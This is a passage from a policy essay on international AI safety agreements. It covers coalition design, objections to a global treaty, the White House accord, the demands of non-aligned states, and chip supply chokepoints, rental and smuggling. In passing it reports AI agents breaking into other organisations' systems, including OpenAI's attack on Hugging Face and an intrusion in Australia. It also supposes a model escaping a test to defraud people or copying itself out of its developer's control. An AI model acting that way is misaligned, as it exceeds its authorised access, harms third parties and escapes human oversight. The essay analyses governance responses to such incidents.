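The tipping point rises from 60% to 80%. For AI services, a coalition without the United States would probably start far below 80%. Hospitals, banks and software companies in most middle powers use American models, and many run them on American clouds. Their governments would be asking them to give up the best available tools to impose a penalty that American developers might barely notice at first.

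A full ban on selling chipmaking machines to China would cost the Netherlands far more than Finland, because China accounted for more than a third of the Dutch company ASML's machine sales in 2024. Members would have to compensate the states whose companies lost the most, since those states would otherwise have the strongest reason to leave.

The middle-power agreement's drafters reply that the 20% clause protects members from outsized costs before the coalition has any leverage. They expect the balance to improve as the coalition grows, because members trade freely with one another and each new member makes staying out more expensive. That seems right once the coalition is large, but at 20% its members would still be cut off from most of the world's AI industry, and the clause would stop protecting them when they needed it most.

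Trager and colleagues' design could be easier on dependent states. A certified state could still buy American AI if the United States were also certified, so the effect on dependent states would depend on how the US government responded. Scholefield and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving penalties out of their treaty. They mention benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI development, and cite research suggesting that it might also appeal to leading states because it could bring them customers.

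A coalition could combine the two by restricting chip exports first and waiting to restrict imports of AI services until it had replacements. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and members could pool money and computing power to improve their models. Open-weight models would also help, but many of the strongest are Chinese. The coalition would have to decide whether a hospital using one it had already downloaded was still importing AI from a non-member.

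## The case against a worldwide agreement

Opponents of a worldwide agreement have four main objections. The leading country could lose its advantage under a treaty while its rivals cheated. A global authority could fall under the control of interest groups or hold back useful technology. AI could change faster than countries can negotiate. And national, regional and industry arrangements might be enough without everyone's consent. Each objection needs its own reply, because a treaty that nobody could cheat on might still take too long to negotiate or give officials too much power.

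### Giving up a lead

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in "superintelligence", his word for AI. He said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026), but added that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management. At the UN in September, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had said that the West should lead the development of AI and that he fully shared Trump's view. Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) linked that view to the US policy of rejecting supranational rules.

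McBride and Thierer (2025) give the fullest version of this objection in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, an article for the legal website Lawfare. They argue that America's lead in AI strengthens its economy, armed forces and cyber defences. In their view, a treaty would restrain American companies, but governments that feel threatened break their promises and authoritarian governments would never consider themselves bound, so rivals would use the pause to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

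McBride and Thierer also doubt that inspectors could catch countries that broke an agreement. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, and the materials were scarce, expensive or hard to move. With AI, people disagree about what "safe" means even within one country, and the cost of training a capable model is falling. An inspector would need deep access to models, data and code. Companies had refused to give even the first AI safety institutes early access to their models, so McBride and Thierer think it highly unlikely that rival states would do better.

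This is a serious problem for rules on testing, but less so for a limit on very large training runs, which are harder to hide. A treaty could also protect the United States from complying alone. A minimum participation clause could suspend American obligations until China joined, and a right to withdraw would limit the loss if China later cheated.

McBride and Thierer cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding text on military AI as a sign that authoritarian states will not take part in a worldwide agreement. But the United States later declined to sign a similar text in A Coruña, so such a refusal is weak evidence of whether a government is authoritarian.

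Some safety measures would reduce a country's lead more than others. Suppose that the United States is a year ahead, that compulsory testing delays each American release by two months, and that China ignores the rule. The lead would shrink to ten months. If every delay also held up work on the next model, and developers released two generations a year, the lead would be gone in three years. A ban on further training, if China ignored it, would eliminate the lead in one year. Incident reporting would hardly reduce it.

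A lead also does not by itself prevent accidents at home. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harmed another American company, and America's lead over China didn't prevent it. A lead can give developers time to test their models more thoroughly, but a government that puts protecting the lead above everything else will be reluctant to let them use that time.

### Who would control a global authority

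Milei's own objection, which he made to the General Assembly, is that the state is made up of men, officials and bureaucrats, and that giving them control of innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. According to Aries Online's *Milei en la ONU*, he compared AI to the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which he said had extended human abilities instead of causing the catastrophes people feared. He therefore saw fear of AI as no reason to expand state control.

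Economists have a more detailed account of how regulators go wrong, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies it to a single national AI regulator. AI companies know far more about their models than the regulator does, so officials come to rely on the companies' judgement, even if nobody is corrupt. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and one powerful regulator would give them one place to lobby for restrictions. They might, for example, ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

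A bad rule would probably do more harm if it applied worldwide. If a national regulator makes a bad rule, people can see how other countries manage without it, and companies can move. Under a single global rule, they could do neither. This objection is strongest against designs like the MIRI draft, in which two governments would decide which AI systems everyone else may train. It is much weaker against incident reporting, because an office that collects reports cannot forbid anyone to build anything.

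Milei's historical examples are also less reassuring than he suggests. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the 19th century, and Congress responded with safety laws in 1838 and 1852. Those laws followed accidents, whereas Milei objects to pre-emptive regulation. But a rule against AI agents breaking into other people's systems would not be pre-emptive either, because agents have already done so. Waiting for an accident is also harder to defend when the first one could be a catastrophe.

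Speaking about Argentina's claim to the Falkland Islands, Milei complained in the same speech that UN resolutions have no consequences, according to Diario El Zonda's *Milei cuestionó a la ONU y renovó el reclamo por Malvinas*. An ineffective UN could still meddle, but the weaker it is, the less reason there is to fear that it will freeze innovation.

### Treaties that arrive too late

Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year, as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Diplomats work more slowly; the Council of Europe's convention took two years to negotiate and was still not in force more than two years later. If Ball's rate held for four years, a capability that cost $100 million when talks began would cost $1 million when the negotiators agreed on a text, and $10,000 two years after that. A treaty designed for a few rich companies would then have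 to deal with anyone who had $10,000 to spend.

The technology can also change in kind. Lawmakers had drafted many of their thresholds on the assumption that a model's abilities came mainly from its first, largest training run. Developers then produced reasoning models, which get much of their ability from further training, and Ball notes that many of those thresholds would not have covered them. He would regulate the company instead of the model, since a company's identity changes less often.

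A treaty could do the same. It could also leave the technical details to a body that can change them quickly, as the MIRI draft does by letting an official alter a training threshold overnight. Some duties, such as warning the victim of an intrusion within 72 hours, hardly need updating because a company can carry them out whatever kind of model was responsible.

National governments are slow too. The White House (2026) proposed a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, but it had not become law by the start of July. The time a treaty takes is therefore a reason to begin with simple duties and interim arrangements. It justifies giving up on a treaty only if the danger will have passed, or become unmanageable, by the time the treaty takes effect.

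### Many arrangements instead of one

A binding global agreement on AI safety is unlikely to come in time because rival states do not trust one another enough to share what they know about dangerous models. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends polycentric governance, in which several authorities make rules for the same problem and none is in charge of the rest. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how such systems manage shared resources. Under this approach, a few willing governments and companies can start now, and others can join as trust grows. Their procedures need to be compatible, which is easier than making them identical.

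Mengesha's main concern is what happens after prevention fails. AI companies have policies for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but hardly any plans for acting together in an emergency. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

- An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control.
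- AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
- A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
- The participants practise, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

A company with a good plan could get access to public computing power or government contracts. It could also post a bond and lose it if it broke its promises. One country could set this up alone, and two countries could link their registries later. If OpenAI had filed a plan for an agent that enters a foreign government's systems, someone might have noticed ahead of time that the company lacked the contact it would need in Canberra.

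The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. Companies could file impressive plans that they had no means or intention of carrying out, and those with the most to lose could influence the choice of scenarios. The least careful developer could stay out. Voluntary cooperation may be especially fragile when nobody knows where the danger begins. In climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players who wanted to cooperate still contributed too little when they were unsure how much was needed to avoid a catastrophe. Developers face similar uncertainty because nobody knows which model will be the first to be too dangerous.

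Polycentric arrangements suit incident reporting and emergency response better than a training limit, which a single outsider could undo. Mengesha objects to waiting for a worldwide agreement, not to having one. Such an agreement could begin with local arrangements.

### Rejecting global rules while talking to China

The US government rejects global regulation but is negotiating with China about AI, most recently in Shenzhen. Polycentric governance fits this approach best, since Mengesha recommends bilateral agreements as one starting point.

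The argument about America's lead is also compatible with the talks, but only while they remain non-binding. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety wise and oppose only formal constraints. They consider China's promises worthless, and the United States would have to rely on those promises if it signed a binding limit on training with China. The objections about capture and delay do not rule out bilateral talks, but they give no particular reason to hold them with China.

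Trump justifies his policy by pointing to America's lead and attacks "globalist" rules, much as Milei does. But his government's actions look more like a first step towards a polycentric arrangement. The government may not intend to go further, and an exchange of advice on testing between two governments is much less than the network of compatible procedures that Mengesha has in mind.

### What would take the place of a treaty

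Most opponents of a treaty still want some safeguards. They would rely mainly on national law, liability, private certification, defensive use of the best models, and voluntary commitments.

A government can enforce its own national laws, and American and British laws could have covered the known incidents of 2026. But a government that fears losing its lead in AI may not pass such laws, and other countries where the harm occurs have no vote in its legislature.

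Ball calls liability, which lets victims sue, the default way the United States governs frontier AI development, but thinks it works badly when customers misuse a model. Almost any crime involves some intelligence, so a developer could be liable for nearly everything people do with its product. The system is also unpredictable and expensive. Only about half of the compensation in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the country's vaccine injury scheme.

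He does think a company should be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people. The attack on Hugging Face resembled that case, so liability might work for accidents of this size. Liability would not work for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Liability also depends on where the company is. When Milei offered limited liability, Argentina was debating a bill to allow non-human corporations, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). A foreign victim might win a case against such a corporation and find that it had little money.

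Ball would add private certification. The government would license several private bodies to check developers' safety practices. A developer that chose to take part and met the standard would be protected from injury claims over its customers' misuse. Competition should make the bodies faster and more inventive than a single regulator, and harder for any one interest group to control. But developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Ball would therefore have the government oversee the certifiers, so the scheme would still need a law to establish it and a capable public authority.

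Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them. A country with the best models could do this very well, which is one of McBride and Thierer's reasons for protecting America's lead. Other countries would benefit only if they could get those models and had people able to use them. Even Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse the attack on it. India is one of the world's largest users of AI, but The Daily Jagran reports that it still struggles to get access to powerful models. A small state with less to offer would probably find access harder to get.

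### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

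Each company undertakes to do four things:

- monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole process, with reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

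These are sensible precautions, but the signatories named no common auditor and set no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. They agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they agree on those standards, two companies could both claim to comply after very different audits.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reported. An auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would report this to the company's own board. None of the four undertakings requires the company to tell the government, the public or a victim abroad. There is no penalty for ignoring the auditor, so a company that broke its word would risk only its reputation and Trump's displeasure.

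Supporters can point out that the accord took effect at once and covers several of the world's leading developers, including two whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems. It could also become stricter. According to the text, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, governments could eventually write the measures into law, and the companies promise to adopt them either way. An American law could provide a remedy if companies broke their promises, but it would leave other governments to regulate their own developers.

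## The case made by non-aligned states

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, and many of their governments complain that others are deciding the future of AI without them. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments outside the US-led and China-led groupings made three distinct demands that can look like a single call for inclusion.

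| Demand | Governments that pressed it | What would not satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on the rules | Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo | Cheap access to models that others test and control |
| Access to the technology | Bangladesh, DR Congo, Saint Kitts and Nevis | A vote, without the computers or skills to use AI |
| Freedom from rules that fix today's ranking | Pakistan, India | A limit that applies to new models and spares existing ones |

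A state could get any of these without the others. For example, an American company could sell Bangladesh cheap access to its models without giving it any say over how to test them. A UN body in which every state had a vote could still adopt a limit that kept states in their current ranking.

### A vote on the rules

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, said Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules", as Jahangir and Hendrix reported. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards" they had little part in writing, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say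 in shaping AI future*.

None of these speakers explicitly asked for a vote, and their remarks could mean anything from a consultation to a veto. If each state had one vote, Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would count for as much as India. Under the MIRI draft, neither would have a vote. The United States is unlikely to accept even a weak version of what the speakers asked for. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

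At the Bridgetown summit in November, Mottley also said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that a government should be able to switch off AI it has bought, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Barbados could ask for an off switch in its contracts without waiting for a treaty, but such a small customer may not get one. The switch would not stop an agent that attacked from abroad, as OpenAI's did in Australia. A duty to pay would cover that case, but only if courts in the developer's country enforced it.

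Giving more countries a say could also improve safety tests. According to the Berliner Zeitung, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Testers who work only in English might pass a model whose safeguards fail in Yoruba.

### Access to the technology

Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, so that the digital divide would not turn into an AI divide. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of DR Congo, made the same point and backed a proposed UN fund to build AI capacity. Geoffrey Hanley, acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, said access would involve computing power, data, research, technical skills, energy, cybersecurity and investment as well as an internet connection, according to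 SKN Pulse's *THE NEXT GREAT DIVIDE MUST NOT BE DIGITAL* (2026).

DR Congo and South Africa can offer minerals in return. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, and Lamola wants Africa to process more of its minerals instead of exporting the ore. But minerals probably give them less leverage than ASML gives the Netherlands. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but its largest use is in batteries, so an embargo would hurt car and phone makers well before it stopped anyone from training a model.

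Estimates of the value of access to AI vary widely. The Straits Times cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade under the right circumstances, or less than half a percentage point a year. The same article cites a World Bank report that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they acted quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. A year's delay for safety reasons would mean a small loss under the first estimate and a large one under the second.

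Some kinds of access would make other countries safer too. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A state without such a team can hardly take part in incident reporting, even if it has a vote. Large numbers of advanced chips, however, increase the number of places where someone could train a dangerous model. Governments that want both wide access and a training limit would have to attach conditions to the chips.

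### Rules that fix today's ranking

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI. He added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He meant that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

Pakistan has made this case consistently. A year earlier, its defence minister told the Council that AI must not become a tool of coercion or "technological monopoly" (Hashmi, 2025, *At United Nations, Pakistan Pushes For UN Charter's Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence*). On 24 November 2026 its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that states must not use security measures to block other countries' access to technology (*Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*, in Turkish). But Pakistan accepts some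 limits. In the same speech, Shah called for restraint in military AI and for human control over nuclear weapons (Anews, 2026, *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control*).

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. In Bridgetown, Mottley similarly called for every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

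It is reasonable to fear that a training limit would freeze the current ranking. The MIRI draft would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, so a company that had already trained a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ would have used 36 times as much computation as any latecomer legally could. Testing and incident reporting would not freeze the ranking, although testing costs would burden small developers more than rich ones.

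Governments often compare such a limit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and bars all other parties from having nuclear weapons. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that the developing countries that were wary of AI safety during the Global Digital Compact talks suspected another treaty of this kind. Gopal and Manjunath, two Indian professors, suggest in the *Financial Express* that Xi Jinping may have a related worry that regulation is a way to lock in America's lead.

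Nigeria's position is harder to classify. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix describe this as a rejection of what they call a "risk-first approach". In the text published by Naija News as *Full Speech* (2026), Shettima blames much of the anxiety about AI on distrust between people, and compares AI to a knife, which can kill or can save a life in surgery. He later lists cyberattacks among the dangers that exploit gaps between national responses, and calls for countries to cooperate in response. So Nigeria objected to basing policy on fear, but it neither opposed nor proposed safety rules.

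The knife comparison works for misuse but not for the incidents of 2026, which nobody intended.

### Where these governments disagree

The leaders of South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). India was not among the first signatories. By 20 November, 32 states supported the Call, Global Issues reported.

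The Call asks for both oversight and wider access, so South Africa could sign it and still demand a role for Africa. According to The Jakarta Post, the signatories said that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that do not. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wanted more countries involved.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, took the position furthest from Nigeria's. He said that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be "an unforgivable historical omission", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also accused a handful of companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Pakistan worries that regulation could leave AI in the hands of a few, whereas Lula sees such concentrated control as a reason to regulate.

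India defends every nation's right to build its own models while helping to control who gets the means to do so. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists India, Singapore and the UAE among the signatories of a US-led declaration in November against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. India's two positions are compatible if it expects to be authorised to receive that technology.

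These differences make it hard to negotiate on behalf of "the Global South". An offer of computing power might satisfy Bangladesh but not India, which mainly wants no one to limit what it builds.

### Who has taken part so far

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, contains the best-known evidence of exclusion. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven international AI governance initiatives, and that only seven countries had taken part in all of them. The initiatives were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention, and ministerial declarations from the G7, the Global Partnership on AI and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul.

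The choice of initiatives affects the result. Only G7 members could take part in the G7's declaration, so no more than seven states could have joined all seven initiatives. The count leaves out regional efforts and those of the UN, such as UNESCO's principles. It also treats a government that wrote a text the same as one that only endorsed it, and it is a poor measure of power. China, for example, had joined only the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, while Italy had joined all seven initiatives. The count does show that most governments were absent when a few groups of mostly rich countries agreed on their first principles for AI.

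Attendance has improved since then. According to the Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 had never taken part in a debate on AI before. The first 29 states to sign the WAICO agreement included ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Adding WAICO to the advisory body's count as an eighth initiative would probably reduce the number of states that belong to none. But no state would belong to all eight, because no G7 member has joined WAICO.

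Influence has changed less. In September, the Security Council invited technology executives and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to speak at its AI briefing. Apart from representatives of member states, nobody from the Global South spoke, according to an article in IPS Journal.

### A precedent from the Cold War

Gopal and Manjunath argue that countries without frontier AI could still help the superpowers reach a deal, as non-aligned states did over nuclear testing. In September 1961, leaders at the first summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, in Belgrade, sent emissaries to Washington and Moscow. In 1962, eight non-aligned states at the disarmament talks in Geneva offered a compromise that Gopal and Manjunath say led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Although these states had no bombs, they had numbers, legitimacy and the standing to offer both sides a way to agree without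 losing face.

The eight non-aligned states at the nuclear test-ban talks were Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. The talks had stalled over inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to be able to check whether a tremor was an earthquake or an underground test, and the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies. In April 1962 the eight proposed that national observation posts send their data to an international commission of scientists. If an event looked suspicious, the commission would ask the state concerned to explain, and that state could invite the commission to the site. The proposal did not make clear whether the state could refuse a visit. Both superpowers agreed to discuss the proposal, but each interpreted this point in its own favour. Within two weeks the United States had resumed testing in the atmosphere.

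The treaty instead solved the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and leaving underground tests legal. The United States and Britain had proposed such a partial ban in August 1962, but the Soviet Union had turned it down. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, changed his mind, and American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks, without the eight. Histories of the treaty usually give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis, public alarm about radioactive fallout and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China than to the eight.

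Gopal and Manjunath give the eight non-aligned states too much credit. The eight kept the talks going and gave both sides a text to work on, but the superpowers did not sign the compromise the eight proposed. Non-aligned states could do similar work on AI, for example by designing an inspection body that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. They would still have to wait until both governments wanted a deal.

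### Whether safety can wait for a fair vote

The main objection to the non-aligned states' case is that serious harm could occur before 193 governments settle who gets a say. The second Global Dialogue will not meet until May 2027, and Gill says the framework Guterres wants within a year is neither a treaty nor a regulation. The countries asking for a vote may also suffer most from delay, since many of them have nobody to respond to an attack. A bank in Barbados would be safer if the United States required testing tomorrow, even if Barbados had no part in writing the rule.

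Non-aligned states can reply that governments have little reason to obey rules that others wrote for them. Gopal and Manjunath note that India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and they predict that an AI agreement will fail if it creates the same kind of division.

The treaty's record supports both sides. About 190 states joined it although it gave five of them a privileged position, so an unequal agreement can attract almost everyone. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. Each had enemies to deter, so unfairness was not their only reason. Still, the treaty failed to bind some of the states with the strongest motives to build these weapons. A training limit could fail in the same way if India stayed out, even if a hundred states with no large data centres signed it.

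The objection is strongest for testing before release, which the US government could require on its own. It is weaker for incident reporting, because a state that resents the agreement as other countries' project can sign up, name a contact point and never send a report.

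## How many states could develop or host dangerous AI

An agreement among a few states may be enough if only those states can develop dangerous AI, but it would leave out too many if many more soon can. The count depends on whether the ability in question is training a frontier model, hosting data centres where a foreign developer could train one, or running and altering someone else's open-weight model.

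| Ability | What it takes | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of advanced chips, electricity and experienced researchers | The United States and China, with everyone else well behind |
| Hosting data centres for foreign developers | Land, electricity and permission to import the chips | Perhaps 30 countries |
| Running or altering an open-weight model | One server for a very large model, an ordinary computer for a small one | Almost every country |

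### Where the computing power is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal shares of the large AI clusters that Epoch AI counted in May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

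Training is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg used Epoch's database of notable models to chart the computation used to train frontier models, and nearly all of it belonged to the United States and China.

More countries could host dangerous AI than could develop it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which 39 countries had public cloud regions, and 30 of those countries offered GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for AI. The United States and China together had 49 of the GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The count left out private data centres, and some of the countries had only chips suited to running finished models. Gulf states are now offering energy and capital to attract developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

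Most rich countries have enough money to train large models. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $310 million, which dozens of governments could afford. They would also be less than 0.1% of the world's stock, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. But a developer also needs people who have trained such models before, extra computing power for experiments and failed runs, and a supplier willing to sell it the chips.

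### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Nearly all these chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's lithography machines. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data) and advanced packaging to join the parts. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. A country that lacks access to any one of these suppliers will struggle to produce competitive chips in large numbers.

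China has tried harder than any other country to build its own supply of AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei, its leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1% to 2% of total American production.

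*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn a position like this into power over others. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Governments have used Swift, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, in both ways. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained Swift's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, Swift disconnected Iranian banks to comply with EU sanctions that the United States had pressed for.

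A state with a hub has this power only if it also has the laws and agencies to use it. The United States has both. Its export rules can cover foreign products made with American technology, so it can influence what TSMC sells, and it has pressed the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports. An agreement backed by the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could probably keep the number of states able to train frontier models small for some years, even without other states' consent.

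However, the more often a government cuts others off, the more reason they have to look for substitutes. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, according to The Straits Times. He thought China was probably many years behind.

### Renting chips abroad

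Customers can rent computing power over the internet, so a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. US rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

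The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that computing capacity rented abroad would make up about 24% of the total available to Chinese companies by the end of the year, and 31% a year later. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reported that about three quarters of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. If the 24% estimate is right, and about 10% of the world's capacity is in China itself, Chinese companies can use roughly 13% of the world's capacity.

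On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule against this practice, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre gives companies from China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries access to computing power equivalent to more than about 758 H100s. The supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and treat a refusal to say as a warning sign. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers also need a licence to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a subsidiary of a US company. The department can add other countries later,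 according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because Washington learns who rents the chips and can stop the supply. China's foreign ministry called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, told its data centres to comply, as CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. Malaysia had signed no treaty on the subject. A safety agreement could reach host states in the same way, though they would have as little say in it as Malaysia had in this rule.

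The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips there. It may also exceed the department's legal powers. Its export agency had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and had supported a bill to change that, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

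The threshold is also high enough to allow serious work. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a strong Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 758 H100s could perform that many in about three months.

### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing capacity. The range is wide because investigators and reporters have discovered nearly 300,000, and researchers have to guess at the rest. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

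Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* argues that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the American cloud giants. This limit matters less for safety than for competition, because a single run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 10,000 H100s for four months. The median estimate of chips smuggled into China is 66 times that number. A smaller state would need to smuggle only a small fraction of what has reached China, although it might lack China's network of brokers.

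Some Chinese developers may already depend on chips they cannot legally import. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The claim does not establish whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them.

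### Running somebody else's model

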